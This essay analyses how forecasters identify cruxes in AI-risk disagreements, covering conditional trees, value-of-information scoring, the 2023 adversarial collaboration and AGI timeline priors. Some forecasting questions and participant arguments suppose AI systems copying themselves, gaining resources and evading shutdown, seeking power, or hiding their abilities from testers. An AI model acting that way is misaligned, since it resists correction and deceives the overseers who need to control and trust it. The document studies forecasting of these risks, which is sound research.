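An informal version of this idea comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. In its method, double crux, two people who disagree look for a more concrete disagreement that the first one depends on. Suppose one person supports school uniforms and the other doesn't. The first thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and the second disagrees. If each would change their mind about uniforms on learning they were wrong about this, the claim about clothes is a crux for both of them, and they can look for evidence on it.

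CFAR's procedure starts with defining terms and choosing a specific test case. Each person lists their own cruxes before comparing lists, so that neither copies the other. When they find a crux they share, they both imagine the answer going against them, to check that it would change their minds. If the crux is still too vague to investigate, they look for another one that it depends on.

CFAR considers the search for cruxes the weakest part of the method. Some people have no single crux, only something like eight reasons, any five of which would be enough to support their view. *Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in CFAR's handbook, labels the method "preliminary/tentative", and CFAR's essay reports no controlled test. A commenter on *Double Crux* on the forum LessWrong suspected that the crux itself did little, and that the method may work mainly because it gives people something to do other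 than try to win. An experiment could test this by telling one group to cooperate and another to cooperate and look for cruxes.

Double crux also fits forecasting poorly, because it requires an answer that would reverse someone's position. Someone who puts a risk at 12 percent might raise it to 30 percent after bad news, which is a large change but not a reversal. To compare possible cruxes, a forecaster needs to know how far each answer would move the forecast and how likely that answer is.

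### From interviews to forecasting questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute collected such numbers. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with a forecast of a distant outcome and branches at nearer events, with a revised forecast on each branch. In this study, the distant outcome, or "ultimate question", was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, defined as in the tournament.

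McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three superforecasters from the tournament. They found the experts through their own funders and contacts. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10 percent, while the median expert in the tournament had put it at 3 percent, so this was an unusually worried group. They argue that they didn't need a representative sample to test a way of generating questions.

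Interviews lasted about an hour. The interviewer asked for the expert's probability of extinction, then asked what event with at least a 10 percent chance of happening by 2030 would raise it most. The expert suggested several, chose the best and gave a revised probability of extinction. They usually did the same for 2050 and 2070, following a single path of growing danger, though experts who expected faster progress could choose earlier years. The institute promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions, but experts still tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events. The interviewers later regretted not asking how likely each event was.

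Staff at the institute then drafted the questions, because few of the experts had much practice writing them for forecasters. One expert had imagined AI taking away many people's control over their own lives, as if it had put them on a blacklist. The staff turned this into a question whose answer would be yes if any of several measurable events happened by 2030. These included AI systems blocking at least 1 percent of a country's people from their money for a year, or keeping at least 5 percent of its voting-age citizens out of a national election. The staff also adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was almost certain. They ended up with 75 questions, a few of which they never finished.

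Rating all 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each, and five people who knew the worried experts' views ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. The institute kept nine questions that did well in this round and two chosen at random from the bottom half, and later restored two more. The eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question, estimating the probability of a yes and the probability of extinction if the answer was yes. Eleven worried experts answered a shorter survey of three or six questions each.

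### The value of an answer

The simplest way to calculate the **value of information** uses squared error. Suppose a crux has a 20 percent chance of a yes, and a forecast will become 0.30 if the answer is yes and 0.075 if it is no. The starting forecast has to be the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.12

A yes would raise the forecast by 0.18 and a no would lower it by 0.045. The expected reduction in squared error is the average of the squared movements:

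0.2 × 0.18² + 0.8 × 0.045² = 0.0081

The most that any question could give is the whole of the expected squared error at the start, which is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. The crux is therefore worth 0.0081 / 0.1056, or about 8 percent of certainty. (On the 0 to 2 Brier scale both numbers double and the percentage stays the same.)

The institute uses the logarithmic score instead, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. With U for the ultimate question and C for the crux, its formula is:

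VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It equals the expected improvement in log score from changing a forecast from q to p, if p is right. The institute then divides the result by the value of learning the answer to U itself, which is −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U)), to get a percentage of the maximum, like the 8 percent above.

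The table applies both rules to several cruxes. Ruth and Omar are the invented forecasters who disagreed about a benchmark, and their crux is whether the benchmark's owners will correct its answer key. Eve is the alias of a real participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of AI risk, which produced the *adversarial-collab* data set. The last row comes from one of the eight superforecasters.

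| Crux | Chance of yes | Start | If yes | If no | Share of certainty, squared error | Share of certainty, log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20% | 12% | 30% | 7.5% | 8% | 9% |
| Ruth, answer key | 25% | 30% | 60% | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| Omar, answer key | 50% | 80% | 85% | 75% | 2% | 2% |
| Eve, serious AI cyberattacks | 15% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Superforecaster, AI locks people out | 0.5% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.05% | 5% | 25% |

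The choice of rule makes little difference in the first four rows but a fivefold difference in the last. The superforecaster in that row thought the event very unlikely but would have raised the extinction estimate a hundredfold if it happened. The log score gives a lot of credit for multiplying a tiny probability, while squared error gives credit mainly for changes that are large in percentage points. Sceptics' extinction estimates are often below 1 percent, so the ranking of their cruxes depends heavily on which rule is used.

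The **value of discrimination** applies the same mathematics to two people. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, measure the disagreement between forecasts a and b by adding the divergence in both directions, and then calculate how much the crux should shrink it:

D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

VOD = D now − [w × D if C + (1 − w) × D if not C]

The weight w combines the two people's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means the answer should bring their forecasts closer together, and a negative result means it should drive them further apart.

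In Rosenberg and colleagues' example, Alice thinks AGI is 99 percent likely and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60 percent. Bob puts both at 1 percent. If AGI arrived, Bob would agree with Alice on 60 percent. If it didn't, Bob would drop to 0.4 percent and Alice would stay at 60. Their disagreement is 1.28 now (using base-10 logarithms), and would be 0 with AGI and about 1.53 without it. The combined probability of AGI is 50 percent, so the value of discrimination is about 0.52, or 40 percent of the original disagreement.

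However, neither Alice nor Bob would expect that result. Alice is almost sure that AGI will arrive and Bob will come to agree with her, while Bob is almost sure that it won't arrive and the gap between them will widen. The 50 percent is a compromise between their two confident forecasts, so a high value of discrimination doesn't mean that either of them expects to agree.

### How the new questions compared with popular ones

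For comparison, the institute took ten AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, mostly those with the most participants. The superforecasters rated them in the same way. The table shows the five most informative questions from each source, ranked by average share of certainty on the log score.

| Question | Source | Share of certainty |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
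| AI locks many people out of money, voting or other basic services, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that sought power, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Experts judge cheap extinction-level pathogens feasible, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment, by mid-2027 | Platforms | 0.28% |
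| AI passes a Turing test set for a public bet, by 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation | Platforms | 0.23% |
| Machines match human intelligence, by 2040 | Platforms | 0.14% |
| Restrictions on computing power | Platforms | 0.13% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but chance could explain the difference (p = .10).

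A few strong opinions account for much of the interview questions' lead. The superforecaster in the last row of the earlier table scored the question about AI locking people out at 25 percent of certainty, while the other seven averaged about 0.5 percent. One person's view also raised the score of the question about a million deaths. Even without the top question in each period, the interview questions would be about seven times as informative as the platform questions for 2030 and five times as informative for the later years.

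A bigger problem is that the institute filtered the two sets differently. Most of the interview questions had already scored well in the first round with the same superforecasters, while the platform questions only had to be popular. The two questions the institute picked at random from the bottom half of its own list scored 0.02 and 0.26 percent, no better than the best platform questions. Screening the 265 platform questions it had collected might have turned up some good ones too. The comparison therefore supports the whole process of interviewing, drafting and filtering, but it doesn't show that a typical interview question beats a typical platform question.

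McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that platform users also had no particular reason to write questions about extinction. Almost half of the topic labels on the platform questions concerned AI capabilities and investment, and only 7 percent concerned harm from AI, compared with 20 percent for the interview questions. An organiser who relied on popular questions would learn more about how fast AI was improving than about whether it was becoming dangerous.

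The worried experts found a different question most informative, which was whether 2070 would arrive without an AGI that performed well on tests of both ability and alignment (reliably doing what its developers intend). The answer was worth 14.7 percent as much as certainty to them, and 0.4 percent as much to the superforecasters. If there were no such AGI, the experts' estimate of extinction risk would rise by about half on average, but the superforecasters' would fall by about a fifth. The superforecasters may have assumed that a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all. A conditional forecast reflects everything that an event would suggest about the world, so it isn't an estimate of what the event would cause.

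The experts also expected to learn little from questions due by 2030, which were worth on average 0.6 percent as much to them as certainty, compared with 5.9 percent for later questions (p = .043). With so few people, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant in either group.

Seven of the superforecasters also rated all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions, which produced a full tree. Their average estimate of extinction risk started at 0.94 percent. It rose to about 10 percent if all four answers were yes and fell to about 0.3 percent if all were no.

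The process was expensive, and the experts were much keener to suggest questions than to rate them. A small trial described in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests that a language model might make the process cheaper. At a forecasting conference in 2023, half the participants wrote crux questions. The other half rated these together with questions from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task, without knowing which were the model's. On average, they found the model's questions more informative. Ratings may still be hard to collect. In August 2024 the institute opened four of its top questions to the public through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), partly to see whether such complicated questions would attract forecasters.

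### Expected and actual changes of mind

The value of information measures how far people expect to move their forecasts. Because it is calculated entirely from their own probabilities, it can't show that they will move that far or that moving would make them more accurate. Suppose the crux in the worked example is irrelevant, and the true risk is 12 percent whatever the answer. Someone who then moves to 30 or 7.5 percent increases their expected squared error by 0.0081, the same amount they expected to reduce it by.

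The best test would be to ask the same people again once the questions resolve, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing for the 2030 questions. Until then the evidence is indirect and not very encouraging. In the institute's 2023 study, worried participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues report that three of these 11 participants lowered their estimates during the project because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

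Some superforecasters also changed their forecasts years before any of the tree questions was due to resolve. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one went from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and another from 1 to 4.2 percent. McCaslin and colleagues think that recent events or thinking through the 16 combinations may have caused this. *The promise of conditional forecasting* treats the second possibility as a benefit. In its example, someone starts with an estimate of 10 percent, works through a crux and finds that the conditional forecasts imply 13 percent. This may well make people's beliefs more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

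The conditional forecasts were sometimes unstable. For the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' one-minute estimates of extinction risk if a question resolved yes correlated only 0.2 with the estimates they gave after about 20 minutes of thought. Every respondent scored the question about deep-learning revenue at zero in the quick round, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions after the longer one. Estimates for the later questions were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.92. Respondents also made logical errors at first, such as giving extinction a lower probability than extinction and the crux both happening. The survey flagged these errors and prompted respondents to correct them.

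Experiments on considering the opposite give some reason to think that asking people what would change their minds can help. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer two-option general-knowledge questions. Writing down a reason against their chosen answer improved their calibration, but writing a reason for it did not. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Telling them to be unbiased didn't stop them from favouring the evidence on their own side, but asking how they would have judged the same study if its results had pointed the other way did. Neither experiment involved forecasts of real events. The Good Judgment Project's scenario training improved the accuracy of such forecasts, but it combined questioning one's assumptions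 with several other lessons.

The tree interviews only partly resembled these exercises. By default, the interviewers asked what would make an expert more worried, and most of the experts were already very worried. The interviewers sometimes asked for reassuring events instead, but only when someone's estimate was extremely high. An expert who started at 15 percent could finish the hour with three events that would raise the estimate and none that would lower it.

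## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In the conditional-tree interviews, mostly worried experts described what would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people on both sides of the AI risk debate work on that question together. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's views.

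The institute was also responding to critics of its 2022 tournament. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for AI risk, or that the tournament's experts weren't the right people to make it. The 2023 collaboration covered only AI and used small groups, with moderators who kept the discussion going.

### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. Several members of the concerned group had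 strong public forecasting records, so the two groups did not divide cleanly into good forecasters and experts.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or world GDP stayed below $1 trillion.

The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and later questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's positions and find cruxes. The rest of the debate took place on a forum. The median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

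Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of the most promising into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and asked them to spend about an hour on each of four more. For every question, participants gave the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then worked out the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

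### Small changes, few of them from argument

| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

As a group, the sceptics did not clearly move in either direction. Their median forecast rose but their mean fell. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one only corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

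Three of those six were reacting to the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, and one of them went from 60 percent to 30. Of the other three, one credited the discussions with making it seem likelier that AI could take power without killing everyone, one had found a historical base rate less alarming than expected, and one gave no reason. There was no control group, so the effect of eight weeks of argument could be even smaller than it appears in the table.

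One sceptic multiplied their forecast by ten, from 0.000001 percent to 0.00001 percent, after considering how it might change in the future. They thought there was about a 50 percent chance that events over the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upward. Anyone who expects their forecast to rise should raise it now, so the sceptic did.

The two groups also disagreed about less extreme outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 32 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1 percent. This gap can't be explained by the sceptics' frequent argument that a few people would survive almost anything, because this outcome doesn't require everyone to die.

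Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things in the years to 2030, agreed about those years but not about the longer run, or reasoned differently about the future whatever the subject.

### Whether the groups understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Both groups' arguments for scepticism were that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the evidence for the danger is mostly theoretical. Their arguments for concern were that AI is improving fast, that alignment is an unsolved technical problem, and that competition makes developers careless.

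The concerned group listed the argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right, but the sceptics left it out of their account of the concerned position. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed this important omission. The sceptics may have missed the argument, or they may have understood it and thought it weak, since the survey asked for the best arguments, not a complete summary.

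Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement "moderate" at the start of their report and "strong" at the end. "Moderate" seems right. Recruitment made it less likely that anyone would change their mind, because the sceptics had already spent months in the tournament, and anyone its arguments had persuaded would probably not have qualified as a sceptic. The concerned participants also spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics.

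Adversarial collaborations don't always change participants' beliefs, even when they produce new data. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Clark and Tetlock, 2025) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had completed such projects. About 34 percent said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change and 41 percent said it was complicated. Scholars in these collaborations typically design studies to test their competing predictions. The participants in the AI collaboration had mostly arguments to consider, so it isn't surprising that their beliefs changed so little.

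### Cruxes due by 2030

If the disagreement were about the next few years, the right near-term question should have brought the groups together, but none came close. For six questions, the table gives each group's median probability of a yes and the median value of learning the answer, as a share of the value of certainty.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Share of certainty, concerned | Share of certainty, sceptics |
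|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Careful thinkers mostly accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
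| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |

The lists differ because the groups were unsure about different parts of the argument. Concerned participants mostly assumed that a powerful AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, so they had most to learn from news about alignment. The sceptics doubted both that anything could kill everyone and that AI would seek power, so they had more to learn from progress in lethal technology, or from an AI that interfered in an election on its own initiative.

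For both groups, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but the question is an unhelpful crux because it doesn't identify the evidence. The answer can also widen the disagreement. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 6 percent, and if they didn't, it would rise to about 32 percent. Most sceptics wouldn't change their forecasts in either case. One said that these researchers seemed to think very differently and hadn't been convincing so far, so a change in their views might not mean much.

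Several popular topics had no informational value for the median person in either group. These included whether US economic growth would average 4 percent a year until 2030, whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release, and whether AI would become a partisan issue.

The concerned group expected to learn most from a question with a later date, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. They expected the answer to be 8.93 percent as informative as certainty about the risk, but disagreed on whether such growth would be good or bad news. Vincent (all the names are aliases) put the risk at 60 percent if it happened and about 14 percent if it didn't, because he thought an AI that could transform the economy could probably also destroy the world. Stella put it at 1 percent if it happened and about 20 percent if it didn't.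 The question excluded production by AI outside human control, so she thought a yes would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Across both groups, ten people would become more worried if such growth happened, eight would become less worried and four neither.

These rankings are uncertain. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from their participants to see how much the order depended on chance. The growth question and the question about alignment researchers stayed near the top of the concerned group's list, but much of the order below them could be noise, as could most of the order in the sceptics' list.

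Individual forecasts could be unstable too. One question was about two AI-caused disasters, the second roughly ten times as bad as the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37 percent if both disasters happened. After about an hour on an almost identical question, the median was 17 percent, which implies that the disasters would reduce the risk. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

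### A test that mattered to both groups

The most promising question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make effective plans to copy themselves, can acquire resources and can evade shutdown outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, this question was the best crux for 33, and a ten-minute version of it was the best for another 16.

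Many arguments for AI risk rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Most sceptics accepted that this was possible but wanted to see it happen. If they did, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. A sceptic called Kim would go from 0.02 percent to 5 percent, reasoning that one mistake or a malicious person could then release a self-copying AI that nobody could track down.

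The more likely answer, no, would mildly reassure the concerned group, because it would mean several more years of progress without these abilities. Their median would fall from 25 percent to about 23.

Some people read the question differently. Ume, one of the most worried participants, would lower a forecast of 60 percent to 3 percent if the answer were yes, reasoning that a dangerous AI capable of all this would probably hide its abilities, so one that openly showed them to its testers was probably safe. James, a sceptic, pointed out that a model might only just pass, and that the alarm would lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Another sceptic suspected that safety organisations had an incentive to announce a yes.

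The estimate that this crux would close about 5 percent of the gap comes from one middling pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael:

| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They are 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to 30.3 points and a no would narrow it to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two chances of a yes into one of about 22 percent, which gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point less than now. (Their own figure is 21.5, apparently because they took the 5.35 percent reduction on their logarithmic measure and applied it to the gap in points.)

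Yael would expect the gap to still average 22.7 points after the answer, because someone with consistent beliefs can't expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction. The predicted narrowing comes entirely from Blake's belief that a "no" is more likely than Yael thinks.

Because the sceptics start with such low estimates, they also can't consistently expect any one crux to raise those estimates much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently give more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent. Several surprises together could still raise it substantially. In the conditional-tree study, superforecasters who started near 1 percent said they would raise their estimates to about 10 percent if all four leading questions were answered yes. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations, so their result covers only single cruxes.

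### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields (the median probability was 90 percent among sceptics and 88 percent among concerned participants). But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

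Sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. AI might handle most tasks but still need people for some that are hard to automate, as had happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve much more slowly than software. The median sceptic also gave a 20 percent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4 percent chance.

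In one forum exchange about the speed of AI progress, Kim noted that many technologies help to improve themselves without any explosion, as when trucks carry truck parts or computers help to design computer chips. Kim added that the laboratories could already hire many more clever people if they thought it was worth the money. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that skilled AI researchers are scarce and slow to train, while copies of an AI researcher would be cheap and could keep improving themselves. Kim answered that Google had plenty of money and still chose not to hire more, and a third participant added that building data centres takes a lot of time and resources. This was an inside-view debate about what limits research, and neither side had much data.

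A survey suggested by one participant covered a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10 in the median country.

| When at least one of these happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

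The last row implies a 40 percent chance of disaster for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. (The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100 because each figure is a separate median.) A journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, came out in Risk Analysis in 2025. Its abstract, reproduced on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, reports that the groups' differences shrank as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond, by which time both groups put the risk at 30 to 40 percent.

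The survey changed the period and the list of outcomes at the same time. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was more than 160 times the sceptics'. With the wider list and the same deadline, it was less than five times as high, so most of the narrowing in the ratio comes from counting less extreme disasters. The longer period matters more in percentage points, because the gap on the wider list is about 27 points for 2100 and 10 for the full thousand years. Much of the sceptics' 30 percent may be about misery or partial collapse centuries from now, so it doesn't mean that they had come to accept the concerned group's story.

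### Slow change and extinct species

The fourth explanation concerns how people reason about any unfamiliar future. Both groups used the outside view but chose different reference classes. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived for a very long time. Blake also listed earlier scares that came to little, such as the Y2K computer bug and the predicted "population bomb". The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. Large mammals died out on most continents, and the other human species went extinct.

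These classes give such different answers because each leaves out something the other side considers essential. Humanity has survived this long without ever sharing the planet with something more intelligent. The extinct species didn't design humans or choose when to release them. That record also includes many animals that still live alongside people, and Blake observed that nobody has seriously tried to kill every cockroach.

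The concerned participant who changed a forecast because of a base rate had looked more closely at this class. The record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction was less clear than this person had thought, so they lowered their estimate from 22.9 percent to 17.5 percent. This is a single case, but it suggests that people might make more progress by checking the cases in a reference class than by arguing over which class to use.

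### Arguments with many steps

Sceptics often described extinction as requiring a long series of steps: someone builds a superintelligent AI, it has harmful goals, people lose control of it, and it is able to kill everyone and does so. If each of four steps has a 30 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent.

Teshi, in the concerned group, pointed out that many of its members did the same calculation for survival. Suppose humanity survives only if developers solve alignment, every leading laboratory uses the solution, governments stop reckless competitors, and all of this happens in time. If each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, which leaves a 59 percent chance of extinction.

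The arithmetic is correct in both chains, but the two estimates can't both be right. The chain to extinction covers only one route, so other routes would add to the risk. The chain to survival assumes that every condition is necessary, so the risk is lower if humanity could fail at one and still survive. The result also depends heavily on the probability given to each step. At 60 percent per step instead of 30, the sceptic's chain gives 13 percent. Choosing which outcome needs the long list of conditions therefore has a large effect on the result, even before anyone estimates a probability.

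The sceptics also objected more generally that long theoretical arguments about the future are usually wrong, however sensible each step sounds. Blake thought the world was too complicated for such theories unless they had a firm basis in something like mathematics. Stella, on the other side, agreed that this objection had force and treated it as a base rate, noting that arguments with many steps, vague terms and no direct evidence often fail. Wesley replied that the basic case was short: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, are making progress, and don't know how to control what its goals would be.

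One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group's style of reasoning resulted from its position, because someone who expects a break with the past has to give a multi-step explanation, while someone who expects continuity can point to the record. Another reader agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned side, because a position that is hard to argue for is also less likely to be true. This reader saw the failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records as strong evidence against the argument, and added that AI safety researchers have a personal stake in believing that their work is vital. A third asked whether the concerned group also trusted such arguments on other subjects, and thought this might be special pleading if it didn't.

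The sceptics' forecasting record should be taken seriously, but it comes mostly from short-run geopolitical questions, and superforecasters as a group underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Their record is a reason to distrust long arguments in general, but a weaker reason when the arguments are about how fast AI will change. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to test whether people who trust multi-step arguments forecast less accurately, and such a test would be more useful than more debate.

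### The cruxes by December 2026

The study does not measure accuracy, and most of its questions run until 2030. A question can resolve yes early, though, and one now has an answer. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, a remaining Hilbert problem or a remaining Millennium Prize problem, all famous open problems in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours. This clearly fits the question's wording, though researchers at Open Philanthropy make the formal decision.

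The median concerned participant had given this a 10 percent chance by 2030, and the median sceptic 20 percent. On the 0 to 2 Brier scale, those forecasts score 1.62 and 1.28, which are both poor, though the sceptics' is slightly better. The sceptics were also a little more confident that AI would write long programs without bugs (70 percent against 65). They weren't sceptical about everything AI might do, which is one reason questions about its abilities made weak cruxes. Both groups had said in advance that a mathematical breakthrough would hardly change their estimates of the risk. The concerned group's median would be 20 percent if it happened and about 24 percent if it didn't, and the sceptics' would be 0.12 percent and 0.10 percent.

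A second question, whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release, is still unresolved. The groups' forecasts differed most on this question, with medians of 80 percent for the concerned group and 10 percent for the sceptics. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the government's actions since then amount to licensing in practice. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so on a strict reading the answer is still no. Even a clear yes would do little to settle the larger dispute, because the median person in each group had said that the answer wouldn't change their estimate at all.

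## Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive: reference classes and mechanistic models

The two sides of the 2023 collaboration were about four centuries apart on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. This has never happened, so it has no base rate of its own. Some forecasters treat AGI as one of many ambitious technologies and estimate its arrival from how long such technologies tend to take. Others model what drives AI progress and calculate when it will lead to AGI. Both methods need some numbers that no data set supplies, and the resulting dates depend heavily on the values forecasters choose.

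### Sixty-four years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) set out to estimate the probability that someone would build AGI by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and received only yearly updates on how much effort had gone into AI research and whether it had produced AGI. He then asked what that person could reasonably believe about AGI.

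The simplest method comes from the mathematician Laplace, who asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace's rule treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and begins by treating every possible chance as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). If every year from 1957 to 2020 was a failed attempt at AGI, the chance for 2021 was 1/66. Each further failure lowers it slightly, so the chance of 16 more failures in a row is

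65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

That leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule assumes a 50 percent chance of success in the very first year. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have been 98 percent sure of seeing AGI by 2020. His own version lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. If that is 1/X, then with his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate, the chance of success within the next m trials after n failures is

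m / (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. If the first-year chance is 1/300, the probability of human-level AI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4 percent.

Davidson used reference classes to estimate the chance of developing human-level AI in the first year of trying. He considered several classes, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and developments that transform work and society. For each class, he asked what first-year chance would be sensible for a typical member. He favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and thought anything outside 1/3000 to 1/50 would be hard to justify.

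| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% |

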